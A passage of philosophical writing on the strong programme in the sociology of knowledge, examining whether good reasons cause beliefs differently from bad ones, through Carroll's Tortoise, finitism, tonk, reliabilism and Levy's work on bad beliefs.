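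Achilles asks the Tortoise to grant the missing statement, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it once Achilles has written it in the notebook. Achilles says that the Tortoise must now accept Z, because Z follows from A, B and C. But a reader might accept A, B and C without accepting that if they are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes down this further conditional as D. The Tortoise grants it and asks what would happen if he still refused to accept Z. Achilles answers that logic would "take you by the throat" and tell him he had no choice. The Tortoise thinks that anything logic tells him is worth writing down, so Achilles adds this to the notebook as E. When the narrator returns some months later, the notebook is nearly full. By the Tortoise's count, they have written a thousand and one steps and have several million to go.

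Achilles makes his mistake at C, where he treats the step from the premises to the conclusion as a premise that the Tortoise has overlooked. Adding a premise only produces a longer argument with its own step from premises to conclusion. The Tortoise grants every statement that Achilles writes down and still doesn't draw the conclusion, Z. Getting him to Z must therefore take something other than one more statement to accept.

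Perhaps the Tortoise doesn't really accept C, since someone who sincerely believed A, B and C would surely believe Z. If so, really accepting C includes being ready to move from A and B to Z, and Achilles can't create that readiness by writing in a notebook. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, similarly held that learning to infer "is learning to do something", as well as being taught how statements are related. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in an introduction also called *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, report that Carroll's dialogue received no replies in his lifetime, although logicians had responded immediately to a puzzle he published the year before.

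Saul Kripke made a related point in 1974. A man who has never applied a general statement to a particular case might believe that all ravens are black and that the bird in the garden is a raven, yet not think to conclude that the bird is black. Telling him that every general statement implies its instances won't help. This is a general statement too, so he can't apply it to the one about ravens unless he already reasons in the way we are trying to teach him. Philosophers call this the adoption problem. Kripke raised it against W. V. Quine, who thought that we could revise logic on much the same grounds as any scientific theory. Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, argue that the problem depends on natural assumptions that we can resist.

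Even if they are right about Quine, people do not generally learn to reason by a rule from having it stated to them. *Logical Non-cognitivism* points out that most people can infer competently before they can recognise any principle of logic, and that some who reason well are bad at recognising the principles they follow. People may be born with this skill, or pick it up with their first language or in early schooling. These are all causes that a psychologist or sociologist could investigate.

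### Tonk and the justification of deduction

Barnes and Bloor also asked whether anyone could justify our rules of deduction without already relying on them. Bickenbach, in *Justifying Deduction*, puts the difficulty as a dilemma like the one David Hume raised about induction. We might point out that valid arguments with true premises have usually had true conclusions, but this is too weak to justify our belief that they *always* do. Or we might deduce that our rules are sound, but then we have used deduction to justify deduction.

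In *The Justification of Deduction*, Haack (1976) shows why such a circle is worrying. Modus ponens is the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P then Q". To defend it, suppose P and "if P then Q" are both true. Given what "if" means, if they are true, then Q is true. So Q is true. The last step of this defence is a case of modus ponens. Haack compares it with a bad rule, which she calls modus morons, that lets us infer P from Q and "if P then Q". By this rule, if snow always brings cold weather and today is cold, it must be snowing. But we can defend modus morons in the same way. Suppose Q and "if P then Q" are both true. Then if P is true, Q is true. Q is true, so P is true. The last step is a case of modus morons, and anyone who already reasons that way will find the defence convincing.

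A rule doesn't seem to become valid just because we announce that it gives the meaning of a word. This is a problem for one way of avoiding the circle, which is to say that the rules are valid because of what the logical words mean, so that anyone who understands "and" can infer Q from "P and Q" without further justification. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior mocked this idea by inventing the word "tonk", which has two rules. From any statement P we may infer "P tonk Q", and from "P tonk Q" we may infer Q. Together, these rules let us infer any statement from any other, such as "the moon is made of cheese" from "grass is green".

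Logicians usually reply that a new word must not let us deduce anything in our old vocabulary that we couldn't deduce before, a test that "tonk" fails, unlike "and". But we can't apply this test unless we already know what follows from what in the old vocabulary, so we take most of deduction for granted when we use it. Prior was mocking the idea that any rules can give a word its meaning and are then automatically valid, and *Talking with Tonkers* challenges the consensus that tonk refutes this idea. Even if the challenge succeeds, it doesn't help anyone show that our rules are better than others, because the rules for tonk would then be valid too.

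Barnes and Bloor concluded that deduction is no better justified than induction. In a passage that Kusch quotes in *Relativism in the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge Revisited*, they say that justifications either run in a circle or stop at something that "only has local credibility". If people everywhere still accept modus ponens, that is a fact about people and needs a causal explanation. Barnes and Bloor thought the brain might dispose people to make simple deductions, while custom and specialist training explain much of the logic in textbooks. But an inborn tendency to reason in some way does not justify reasoning that way.

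The argument about justification is less important to the strong programme than it looks. Even if somebody discovered a non-circular proof that modus ponens is valid, Achilles could copy it into his notebook, and the Tortoise could agree with every line and still not accept Z. So we would still need causes to explain why people make deductions, even if philosophers had justified deduction.

### The number after 1,000

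Carroll's reader never doubts what the Tortoise should conclude. Finitism, the view that Barnes and Bloor apply to words like the Karam name for birds and bats, casts doubt on that too. In its standard example, which comes from Wittgenstein, a teacher asks a pupil to keep adding two. He correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000, but then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When she objects, he says that he is going on in the same way.

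Everything the pupil wrote up to 1,000 fits the rule "add two", but it also fits the rule "add two up to 1,000, and four after that". The teacher can remind him of his earlier answers, but they fit both rules. She can tell him to add the same amount each time, but then he has to apply "the same amount" to a new case, and he may do this in an unexpected way too.

Kusch describes two views of what it takes to follow such a rule. A meaning determinist thinks a pupil who has grasped "add two" has a mental state or disposition that already determines which answers are correct. A finitist thinks the pupil extends an analogy with the examples he has learned, and that other things besides those examples influence how he extends it. On this view, going on correctly depends on what other people accept as going on in the same way. Bloor defends a version of finitism in *Wittgenstein, Rules and Institutions*,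 where he treats rules as social institutions.

Finitists can easily explain why nearly everyone writes 1,002 without asking anybody. Our brains are alike, and our teachers corrected us in similar ways. Finitists have more trouble explaining what makes 1,004 a mistake. If a whole community wrote 1,004, apparently nobody would be left who had the right answer. Kusch accepts that different groups may develop their language differently, and that no neutral perspective would show one of them to be absolutely correct. Many people will find this hard to believe when the rule is adding two.

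Finitism is very plausible as a claim about causes, because past examples do not produce the next number unless somebody is disposed to continue them in some way. We can explain why the pupil wrote 1,004 by citing his disposition to continue the series that way, without settling what makes the answer wrong. A determinist also has to explain how the pupil came to have that disposition instead of the usual one, and would presumably look at his teaching and his brain.

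People also have to decide how to apply the rules of logic. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and if we take one grain from a heap, a heap remains. We can then deduce that a single grain is a heap by applying modus ponens 9,999 times. Nobody believes this. Some logicians respond by giving up a premise, and others change the logic. The philosopher Gilbert Harman emphasised that an argument's validity doesn't settle whether to accept the conclusion or drop a premise. Anna and Ben could agree that the essay's argument is valid, and she could then accept its conclusion while he starts to doubt a premise because he finds the conclusion incredible.

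### Whether all rules are equally good

If no rule of reasoning has a non-circular justification, one might infer that all rules are equally good. Sankey's *Constructively engaging with relativism* traces this argument to the sceptics of ancient Greece. Justifying a standard of reasoning requires a further standard, which needs justifying in turn, and this continues without end unless we argue in a circle or accept some standard without justification. On this argument, no standard is justified, so all of them have the same status.

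The last step doesn't follow. If the people of a remote town could check their clocks only against each other, some of the clocks might still be more accurate than others. Modus morons leads from true premises to a false conclusion whenever it is cold but not snowing, while modus ponens never does. This would be true even if nobody could prove it without using modus ponens. Sankey similarly insists that some standards are more reliable than others, though people may be blameless for using the ones they grew up with.

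In *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), Paul Boghossian objected to an earlier part of the argument. As Kusch reconstructs his view, all thinkers are "blindly" entitled to use the system of reasoning they already have. They have to justify it only if they meet an alternative impressive enough to make them legitimately doubt their own, and they may use a rule in its own defence unless they already have grounds to doubt it. Bloor replied in 2007 that people with other systems can claim the same entitlement and argue in the same circular way. This seems a fair reply to anyone who thinks that blind entitlement proves our system superior. But it doesn't show that the systems are equally good, since people can be equally entitled to use systems that aren't.

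The philosopher Markus Seidel (2014) concludes in *Summary and outlook* that the argument fails, and Davis explains why in *Epistemic Relativism*, a review of Seidel's book. If circular justifications are worthless, nobody's standards are justified, and we should be sceptics, not relativists. If they have some worth, the claim that they do is itself a principle about justification, which a relativist can't call absolutely true and most systems of reasoning reject. Seidel also doubts that there are fundamentally different systems, because we could hardly recognise another community's rules as rules of *reasoning* unless they were a good deal like ours. Davis is not sure how Seidel would justify a standard without circularity, which suggests that scepticism remains a problem for everybody.

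This is a serious problem for relativism about standards of reasoning, but much less of one for the symmetry principle. The equivalence postulate is only about why people find beliefs credible, so Barnes and Bloor could give up the claim that no standards are really rational and still ask what causes people to follow modus ponens.

Other critics complain that Barnes and Bloor rely on deduction when they argue that nobody can justify it. Thomas Nagel made this kind of objection in *The Last Word* (1997), arguing that we can't criticise the most basic forms of reasoning from outside because we have to use them to do so. Barnes and Bloor can reply that they never told anyone to stop making deductions, and that relying on deduction doesn't justify it. But Nagel's point does mean that they can't treat modus ponens as optional when they draw their own conclusions, even if they can describe it as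 one custom among others when they study people.

Finding the causes of a way of reasoning also does not discredit it, and Bloor has no reason to deny this. When someone enters 7 + 5 on a pocket calculator, the circuits cause it to display 12, which is also the right answer. Similarly, a person's brain and schooling can dispose her to use modus ponens, and it will still never take her from true premises to a false conclusion.

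### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

If Anna needs a disposition to get from the essay's premises to its conclusion, we may ask what kind. Suppose a hypnotist has arranged that whenever Carl believes it is raining, he comes to believe that his train is late. One belief causes the other, but Carl hasn't inferred anything. In "What is Inference?" (2014), Boghossian argued that a person who infers must *take* her premises to support her conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of this. Carl doesn't take the rain to have anything to do with his train. Ye's account of the basing relation similarly requires a belief that the reason is a good one.

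It is hard to say what taking is. If it is a belief that the premises support the conclusion, it looks just like the Tortoise's C. Anna would believe the premises, and believe that they support the conclusion, and would still have to draw the conclusion. Boghossian therefore suggested that taking consists in following a rule of inference. But to follow a general rule, Anna apparently has to work out that it applies to the case in front of her, which would be another inference. Boghossian saw this problem and thought we may have to accept rule-following as something we can't analyse.

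A defender of the taking condition could instead say that Anna's belief that the premises support the conclusion helps cause her to draw it, but isn't something she reasons *from*. The regress begins only if we treat the belief as an extra premise. This seems to me the best reply, but it again relies on a disposition, since the Tortoise has the same belief and it doesn't lead him to draw the conclusion.

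Other philosophers think inference doesn't require taking the premises to support the conclusion. Crispin Wright replied to Boghossian that a person infers a conclusion if she accepts it for the reason that she accepts the premises. Susanna Siegel describes someone in a post office queue who is struck by the thought that the clerk is kind. He is responding to her tone of voice, her expression and what she tells the customers, but he couldn't say what gave him the idea, and he has no opinion about whether these things support it. Siegel thinks he may still have inferred it. If so, we need some other way to distinguish him from Carl, which returns us to Davidson's unsolved problem of what it is for a reason to cause something in the right way.

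A related question is when inference gives someone a *justified* belief. *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori* (2023) credits Boghossian with first stating it clearly. In some inferences, which Boghossian calls blind, it is enough that the step is valid. In others, the thinker also needs justified beliefs about the step. For example, the printed numbers in a hard sudoku may logically determine the number in the last square. A man who glances at the puzzle and confidently writes the right number has made a valid step, but unless he knows why it is valid, he has only been lucky, and its validity may have had nothing to do with why he wrote that number. One proposal is that a blind inference justifies its conclusion if its rule is part of what gives us a sound concept, such as "and" or "if" but not "tonk".

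The dispute about taking also affects what it means to say that a reason caused a belief. If taking is necessary, every explanation by reasons includes the believer's view of what supports what. An investigator would have to find out whether Anna took the essay's premises to support its conclusion, as well as whether she believed them. If taking is unnecessary, Anna's reasons could have caused her belief without her having any view about whether they supported it, and her account of her reasoning may be a poor guide to what caused it.

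Neither answer separates good reasoning from bad. A gambler who has seen black come up six times takes this to support his belief that red is due, so he satisfies Boghossian's condition just as Anna does. If inference doesn't require him to take the results as support, they can still cause his belief directly, as the clerk's manner caused the belief that she was kind.

Validity is a relation between sentences. In Carroll's dialogue, A and B entailed Z from the start, but this had no effect on the Tortoise, who was not disposed to respond to it. Suppose two students read the same page of Euclid and both come to believe Z. One follows the step, and the other believes any sentence in a geometry book that comes after the word "therefore". Both needed some disposition to get to Z, and the step was valid in both cases, but the second student would have believed Z even if the step had been invalid.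 Carroll's argument doesn't settle whether we can say, as we would like to, that the first student believed Z *because* the step was valid.

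## Whether a reason's being good adds to its power to cause belief

Critics of the strong programme want to say that a student who follows a proof believes its conclusion because the proof is valid, while a student who trusts any sentence that begins with "therefore" does not. If they are right, a reason's being good helps to cause belief, which gives them the special type of cause they need to refute the symmetry principle. But when people say that someone believes something because of good evidence, they may mean something weaker that Barnes and Bloor could accept.

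### Three candidate causes

Miss Knowit, the careful juror, believes that Mr Mansour is guilty because his fingerprints are on the weapon. Learning about the fingerprints may be a cause of her belief. Bad reasoners can share this cause. The juror who consulted her tea leaves had also learned about the fingerprints, and this helped to cause her belief too.

Another possible cause of Miss Knowit's belief is her thought that the fingerprints support it. This distinguishes her from Carl, the hypnotised man, who doesn't think the rain has anything to do with his train, but not from the gambler, who has seen black come up six times and also thinks his evidence supports his conclusion. A thought like this can have the same effect whether it is true or false.

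The fingerprints support the conclusion, and if facts of this kind cause beliefs, symmetry is threatened, because some good reasoners' beliefs have a type of cause that bad reasoners' beliefs lack. The gambler's belief has no such cause, since six blacks do not make red more likely. Anyone explaining a belief would also have to judge the evidence for it before citing this type of cause.

Miss Knowit need not reason *from* the fact that her evidence is good for that fact to help explain her belief, so it may add something to the effect of her thoughts about it. Kusch, in *Scientific Realism and Social Epistemology*, describes a similar dispute about truth. Ian Hacking argued that a list of a cosmologist's reasons for believing in the Big Bang would not include the truth of the theory, so we should not explain the belief by saying that the theory is true. Nick Tosh replied that Hacking was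 confusing justification with explanation. The truth of the theory is not one of the cosmologist's reasons, but it may still help to explain how she came to believe it. It is easier to see how the Big Bang could affect a cosmologist, though, because it left radiation that her telescope can pick up, and evidential support leaves no such physical trace.

Some philosophers still think that a reason's being good has effects. In *The normative force of reasoning*, Wedgwood (2006) gives an account of reasoning on which certain normative facts, roughly facts about how people ought to think, must be causes. He argues that this is compatible with a naturalistic view of the mind, and offers his account as a solution to the problem of deviant causal chains. Davidson could not say what it is for a reason to cause something in the right way, and an account like Wedgwood's could do so by citing normative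 facts.

The gambler who expects red after six blacks is a difficulty for any such account. He too is reasoning, though badly, and no fact about what he ought to conclude can have led him to expect red. Perhaps he is responding to a more modest normative fact, such as that a long streak is sometimes evidence of something. But if bad reasoners also respond to normative facts, responding to them no longer distinguishes good reasoning as a separate type.

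### Norms as causes

Nola has argued since 1990 that if reasons can cause beliefs, they raise a serious difficulty for the strong programme. He thinks historians can properly cite principles of logic and method to explain some scientific beliefs, though not all of them. In *The Edinburgh connection II*, Nola (2003) adds that the programme's advocates overlooked one important way of explaining false and irrational beliefs. As a result, he says, they set up a false opposition between the philosophers' rational explanations and their own causal ones.

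That opposition could break down, because we can explain the gambler's belief by the rule he relied on, that luck evens out, just as we can explain a statistician's belief by the rule she relied on. Both explanations cite reasons, and both can be causal. But this helps Bloor as much as Nola, because it explains good and bad reasoning in the same way. To turn it into an objection to symmetry, Nola needs to show that good rules do something that bad rules do not.

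Nola (2003) complains that sociologists recognise the norms of local practices but leave no role for more robust norms of knowledge and method. They reject such norms because they think the norms would have to transcend nature. Nola is right that this is a poor reason. Boatbuilding customs differ from port to port, but in every port a boat floats only if it can displace its own weight in water, and nothing about that is supernatural. Still, this rule influences a boatbuilder's decisions only if he knows it or has picked it up by trial and error. Norms of reasoning likewise affect what people believe only if people have come to follow them, and people can follow bad norms just as faithfully.

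Freedman makes an objection that does not require robust norms. She accepts that norms of reasoning are local but argues that reflecting on such a norm is still a distinct type of cause. In her example of the bird on the windowsill, she simply saw the bird on the first morning, and only on the second did she ask whether she had formed her belief reliably. Freedman says that if we leave out her norms, we cannot explain why on the second day she felt a duty to hold the belief.

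The example is less decisive than it looks. Freedman would probably have kept believing that there had been a bird even if she had never thought about it again. Her reflection gave her a new ground for a belief she already held, and it would have changed her mind only if she had remembered, say, that she had been half asleep. So her reflection explains her sense of duty better than it explains her belief.

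In another of Freedman's examples, a norm does seem to have decided what someone believes. Freedman knows a Jehovah's Witness who met a man at a bar, had a drink with him and went home with him. He then raped her. In counselling, other survivors have assured her that she is in no way responsible. But her religion forbids drinking alcohol and flirting with men, and her parents, friends and the rest of her community blame her. She blames herself too, because, as she puts it, this is the only rational explanation of what happened. Freedman says that the woman weighed both views, and that her community's norms of rationality arguably decided between them.

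This supports Freedman's claim that a norm can be the decisive cause of a belief. It also shows that such a cause need not favour good reasoning, since the woman's norms led her to a conclusion that is both false and cruel. If commitment to norms is a distinct type of cause, it separates people who reflect on their beliefs from people who don't, and either group can be right or wrong. Freedman has a good case against sameness of type, but the cause she has found is a person's thought that a belief is rational, and her argument doesn't depend on whether the belief *is* rational by any standard other than the local one.

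The same is true of a compromise that Niiniluoto (1991), in *Realism, relativism, and constructivism*, calls a "Weak Programme". He would first explain a scientific community's preference for a theory by the community's evidence and accepted standards, and only sometimes add a sociological explanation afterwards. Since the standards are the community's own, a historian could treat Priestley and Lavoisier alike. But considering the evidence first can hide other causes. Miss Not, the prejudiced juror, had excellent evidence by her court's standards, so an investigator who always started with the evidence would find that it fitted her verdict perfectly and might never discover her prejudice.

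### How to sort causes

Freedman rightly complains that Barnes and Bloor never say how to sort causes into types, but the same complaint applies to her. She says that commitment to a norm is a distinct type of cause, but chooses not to set out the classification that would make it one. Without that classification, calling causes distinct in type is no more informative than calling them the same.

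Barnes and Bloor are in a worse position because of finitism, their own theory of classification. On that theory, the similarities between a cassowary and a parrot do not settle whether they belong in the same category, and the same is presumably true of causes. Following a proof resembles bearing a grudge in some ways and differs in others, and nothing about the two could settle whether they are of the same type. So Barnes and Bloor cannot easily claim to have discovered that the causes of belief are of the same type.

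But some ways of sorting are more useful than others. Doctors distinguish bacterial infections from viral ones partly because antibiotics work only on bacteria. We could similarly sort the causes of a belief by what would change it. If Anna believes that AI is dangerous because of the essay's argument, she should begin to doubt it when someone shows her that a premise is false. If she believes it because she has a grudge against an AI company, learning that the premise is false should make little difference. This test gives Freedman's distinction some content, which the word "social" does not.

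However, it groups the gambler with Anna. If he learned that the casino had misreported the last six results, he would no longer think that red was due. He responds to evidence, even though past results have no bearing on the next spin. To separate him from Anna, we would have to sort causes by whether they respond to the *quality* of the evidence, which would require knowing whether that quality has any effect.

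### Why goodness might be idle

Suppose we knew everything that went through Anna's mind as she read the essay, including each sentence she understood, each premise she accepted and each inference she made. These thoughts were enough to produce her belief in the conclusion, so if we add that the argument was good, we seem to be praising the essay without naming any further cause of her belief.

Jaegwon Kim raised a similar worry about the mind and the brain. If events in a person's neurons are enough to make her arm go up, her decision to raise it seems to contribute nothing. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, state the exclusion principle behind such arguments, which is that if a higher-level property supervenes on a physical property that is sufficient to cause some effect, the higher-level property cannot cause that effect. One property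 supervenes on another if, roughly, having the second guarantees having the first, as being scarlet guarantees being red.

List and Menzies argue that the principle is true in some cases and false in others. They treat causes as difference-makers, an idea that an example of Stephen Yablo's helps to explain. A pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet is enough to produce the peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle and would have ignored a blue one. The difference-maker is therefore that the triangle is red, even though a red triangle always has some particular shade.

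An argument's details might be a specific way of being good, as scarlet is a specific way of being red. The essay Anna read had particular premises and steps. If she would also have accepted a different argument that was equally good, and would have rejected a bad one, then the argument's goodness made the difference to whether she was persuaded.

When the argument is deductive, we do have to compare different arguments, because we can't imagine making a valid argument invalid without changing its words or their meanings, as we can imagine painting the triangle blue. With other kinds of evidence, we can sometimes vary the support while holding everything in the believer's mind fixed. For example, Ebele's car in the driveway is evidence of carpooling on a weekday but not on a Saturday. Folami draws the same conclusion on both days, so the quality of the evidence makes no difference to what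 Folami believes. It would make a difference to a neighbour who considered what day it was.

### Programme explanation

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit had an earlier answer to the exclusion worry. Suppose the water in a sealed flask boils and the glass cracks. Particular molecules struck the glass and broke it, but if they had been elsewhere, others would have done the same. The temperature of the water ensured that *some* molecules would break the glass, though it did not itself strike the glass, which is why we can explain the crack by saying that the water was boiling. Jackson and Pettit call this a programme explanation, because a computer program similarly ensures that suitable electrical events happen in the machine without being one of them.

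Pettit, in *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*, defines a higher-level property as programming for an effect if its actual lower-level realizer produces the effect and any other possible realizer would have done so too. By this definition, the goodness of an argument would program for Anna's belief if the essay convinced her and any equally good argument for the same conclusion would also have convinced her.

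The programming condition alone is too easy to meet. Any valid step in a geometry book would convince a student who trusts the word "therefore", so validity programs for his beliefs, but any invalid step would convince him too. Pettit distinguishes programming from difference-making, which also requires that the property's absence programs for the effect's absence. Validity fails this requirement here, because the student would still believe the conclusion if the step were invalid. Pettit thinks the programme model handles Kim's challenge more simply than difference-making does. He may be right, but a critic of symmetry needs difference-making, because programming does not distinguish a careful reader from a gullible one.

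Kim objected that a property which only programs for an effect does not cause it, but gives us information about the underlying process that does. A follower of Bloor could welcome this. The symmetry principle is about types of cause, so if goodness causes nothing, the causes of belief might still be of the same types on both sides. But this would save only the wording of the principle. People who cite the essay's quality want to explain Anna's belief, and it would be informative to learn that a worse essay would have left her unconvinced.

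### What goodness would have to do

Nobody fully meets either of these conditions. Some good arguments are too long or technical for Anna to follow, and some bad ones are clever enough to fool her. A more realistic claim is that she usually accepts the good arguments and rejects the bad ones, among those she can follow and is likely to come across. If so, whether an argument is good affects what she believes to some degree, and probably more in subjects she knows well.

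Anna responds only to how good an argument *seems*, but its being good may still help to explain why she believes its conclusion. A vending machine has the same limitation. It tests a coin's size, weight and metal, and it will accept a fake that passes all three tests. But if nearly every fake in circulation would fail at least one, it is reasonable to say that the machine released the chocolate because the coin was genuine. This would not be reasonable for a machine that accepts any disc of the right size. Genuineness also helps to explain why the better machine has its tests, since its makers chose them to keep out fakes. In the same way, Anna's teachers may have corrected her fallacies because they were fallacies.

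Barnes and Bloor could agree with all of this and still point out that the machine treats a good fake exactly as it treats a genuine coin. Whether a coin is genuine or an argument is good enters the explanation only when we ask what would have happened with other coins or arguments. An investigator who traced the steps from Anna's reading to her belief might find the same kinds of steps in someone who had been persuaded by a clever fallacy.

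Arithmetic gives the critics a better argument. A teacher asks her class to multiply 17 by 24. To explain why one pupil wrote 408, it may be enough to say that she did the sum correctly, because any correct method would have given her that answer, whether she used long multiplication or took 72 from 480. To explain why another pupil wrote 418, we need to know which mistake he made, such as carrying 3 where he should have carried 2, because most mistakes would have given him some other number. So correctness, unlike incorrectness, can program for a particular answer.

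Bloor could reply that a shared mistake can explain an answer in the same way. If the teacher had taught all her pupils to carry one too many when they multiply, we could explain why a pupil wrote 418 by saying that he used the class's method. The reply is right that following a rule can explain an answer whether the rule is good or bad. But different correct methods give the same answer without anyone arranging it, whereas different faulty methods would agree only by luck. Citing correctness therefore covers all the correct methods at once, and citing a single mistake never covers so wide a range. This asymmetry does not depend on how we choose to sort causes.

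Whether a reason is good matters most to explaining a belief when the evidence leaves only one answer. Careful readers of an essay about the future of AI may reasonably disagree about how likely its conclusion is, so Anna's good reasoning alone could not explain why she settled on one figure. Even with the sum, the teacher would have to check that the first pupil hadn't copied 408 from her neighbour, because a pupil can give the correct answer without working it out correctly.

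People may respond to the quality of the evidence in forming some of their beliefs but not others. Kusch discusses a study by Steven Shapin of phrenology in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. Phrenologists believed that the mind has between 27 and 35 faculties, where philosophers had traditionally recognised six. They also believed that each faculty has its own organ in the brain, and that the shape of the skull shows how large these organs are. Many phrenologists came from the rising middle class, and Shapin argues that the theory appealed to them partly because a larger number of faculties made a greater division of labour seem natural. But the phrenologists also studied the brain closely. They were the first to recognise that its grey and white matter have distinct functions, and they noticed that it consists mostly of fibres.

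Shapin's explanation covers both what the phrenologists got right and what they got wrong, as symmetry requires. Their social interests may have drawn them to the whole theory, but the evidence probably influenced their beliefs about fibres much more than their beliefs about skulls. If dissections had shown few fibres, they would presumably have reported few. But when a skull's shape did not match its owner's character, they could say that another faculty was restraining the one the shape indicated. A historian can discover this difference by asking the same questions about both beliefs.

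### Informants who scratch their noses

Reliabilists reject the common assumption that a belief's merit depends on what goes on inside the believer. That assumption may make good reasons seem to need some special causal power. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that mostly leads to true beliefs, even if the believer cannot defend it. Kusch notes that David Papineau used this view in 1988 to argue that sociologists do not discredit science by finding social interests behind scientists' beliefs. A scientific community may reliably reach the truth even if its members are partly pursuing other goals.

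Lewens goes further in *Realism and the strong program*, and argues that a realist who accepts this view of justification can also accept strong forms of symmetry. In one of his examples, two people with equally good eyesight each look into a room. One room is ordinary, and the other is an Ames room, whose slanted walls make it look rectangular from the viewing point. Each person believes that the room is rectangular. The first belief is true and justified, and the second is false and unjustified, yet a neurologist would explain both in the same way.

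As Kusch reports, Lewens also points out that reliability can depend on the community. Believing what other people tell us, for example, is reliable only if enough of the people around us tell the truth. Suppose that children in two societies learn to believe people who scratch their noses when they speak. These informants nearly always tell the truth in one society but rarely do in the other. The same upbringing then gives people justified beliefs in the first society and unjustified beliefs in the second. A sociologist could explain both sets of beliefs in the same way, and a philosopher could still say that only one set is justified.

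In cases like this, the goodness of a reason adds nothing to its power to cause belief. Someone in the first society who sees an informant scratch his nose has a better reason to believe him than someone in the second, but she is no more likely to do so. The informants' reliability could still explain why the first society has kept its custom. Parents there may teach their children to trust nose-scratchers because this has served them well. In the second society it must have served people badly, so the custom needs some other explanation, perhaps that the nose-scratchers are priests. Individual beliefs in the two societies would then have the same type of cause even though the customs behind them had different types of cause.

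Kusch objects instead that reliability is not a natural fact. Suppose Jones sees a barn façade from a distance and believes it is a barn. Whether looking from a distance is a reliable method depends on the ratio of barns to façades, and that depends on where we count. The method is reliable if we count only the county, which has ten barns and one façade, but unreliable if we count the surrounding province, which has ten barns and ninety façades. The ratio might be reversed again in the state as a whole. Kusch concludes that people have to choose the class of cases before anyone can measure reliability. He thinks this prevents Lewens from using reliability to escape Bloor's view that there are "only locally credible reasons".

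People have to choose the area, but they don't choose how many façades are in it. So Kusch has shown that claims about reliability are incomplete until we name an area, but not that they are merely local opinions. His example also supports Lewens in one respect, because whether we count façades in the county or in the province makes no difference to why Jones believes that he saw a barn.

Lewens's reconciliation works best when the same way of forming beliefs succeeds in one place and fails in another. It does not help with the gambler, whose method would fail in any honest casino. According to Kusch, Lewens thinks that reliabilism *often* fits with symmetry, and the examples don't support a much stronger claim.

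### Good reasons for false beliefs

Many people who reject well-established science may be more like someone looking into an Ames room than like the gambler. Levy (2022) argues for this in detail in *Bad Beliefs*. By a bad belief he means, roughly, one that conflicts with what the relevant experts think even though their view, or the evidence for it, is widely available. His main examples are the denial of climate change, evolution and the safety of vaccines. Levy had begun a book that blamed such beliefs on failures of rationality, but changed his mind during the Covid lockdowns. He now thinks that, in central cases, wholly rational processes produce them.

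Levy compares someone with bad beliefs to a tourist who gets lost because pranksters have tampered with his map. The tourist read the map correctly and had no reason to suspect it, so there was nothing wrong with his reasoning. Most of us are in a similar position with science, because we can't check the temperature record or the vaccine trials for ourselves. We rely on what Levy calls higher-order evidence, which concerns how reliable the evidence is and how other people are responding to it. For example, we give more weight to testimony that comes from several sources, or from people who seem to be experts or to share our values. Levy says that people with bad beliefs hold them for "roughly the same sorts of reasons" as other people hold good ones. Both groups defer to sources they have grounds to trust, but one group's sources are unreliable.

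This account is much more symmetrical than the one Newton-Smith gave of the slave owner. A sociologist who follows Levy can cite reasons for beliefs she rejects as well as for those she shares, and she doesn't have to look for a hidden interest whenever somebody is wrong. She relies on her own view of the science when she calls a source unreliable, but the source's unreliability explains why the belief is false. To explain why people hold it, she has to find out what made the source look trustworthy.

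Levy's symmetry differs somewhat from Bloor's, however. Levy says that the processes behind bad beliefs are rational because they respond appropriately to evidence "as evidence". If he is right, the quality of people's reasons makes a difference to both true and false beliefs, and people would have believed something else if their higher-order evidence had pointed the other way. That gives true and false beliefs the same type of cause, but only by treating most of the false ones as rational. Bloor's principle also covers irrational beliefs, to which Levy's explanation would not apply.

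It is also doubtful whether all deference is as rational as Levy suggests. A patient who can't assess a vaccine trial may sensibly trust a doctor who shares her values, since he is less likely to want to mislead her. But if his predictions keep turning out wrong and she goes on trusting him because he is on her side, the shared values play the same role as Miss Not's prejudice, and calling them higher-order evidence would hide this. Levy argues that psychologists have mistaken many reasonable responses for irrational ones because they overlooked higher-order evidence. He may well be right about many of them, but someone would still have to show, for each belief, that people's trust depends on how trustworthy their sources appear to be.

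## How to tell whether an argument made the difference

In "Anti-Latour", Bloor argues that electrons helped to cause physicists' beliefs about electrons but do not explain why physicists disagreed about them. From 1909 Robert Millikan measured the electric charge on tiny drops of oil and concluded that charge comes only in multiples of one smallest amount, the charge of the electron. In Vienna, Felix Ehrenhaft made similar measurements on particles of metal and found much smaller charges, which he attributed to "sub-electrons". Bloor thinks that Millikan was basically right. If so, electrons were also present in Ehrenhaft's experiments and helped to cause his *not* believing in them. Bloor says that the electron therefore "drops out of the story" when we ask why the two men disagreed.

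Similarly, if Anna and Ben read the same essay and only Anna was convinced, the essay's argument does not explain why they differ. It may still explain why Anna believes something today that she did not believe last week.

### Bigfoot and the umbrella

Lewens, though sympathetic to symmetry, objects to this reasoning in *Realism and the strong program*. He imagines that Jim meets Bigfoot and John does not. Bigfoot then helps to explain Jim's belief in Bigfoot, but not John's lack of belief. So an object can help to explain a disagreement if only one person met it. Lewens adds that two scientists may also encounter the same object in very different ways. This could be true of the two physicists, since Ehrenhaft's particles were smaller than Millikan's oil drops and it was harder to be sure of their density and shape.

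Nick Tosh made a similar point independently. If we heat some bacteria, those with thin cell walls may die while those with thick walls survive. The walls explain which bacteria die, but only because they determine what the heat does to each one. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, discusses both examples and adds another, in which it rains on two people and only the one without an umbrella gets wet. The umbrella explains the difference between them, but the rain still made one of them wet.

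Kochan (2010) defends Bloor in *Contrastive Explanation and the 'Strong Programme' in the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge*, arguing that Tosh and Lewens misunderstand what the strong programme is trying to do. Kochan emphasises that we always explain why one thing happened *rather than another*. To explain why Jim believes that Bigfoot, rather than his mother, is in the cave, we have to say both that Bigfoot is there and that Jim's mother is not.

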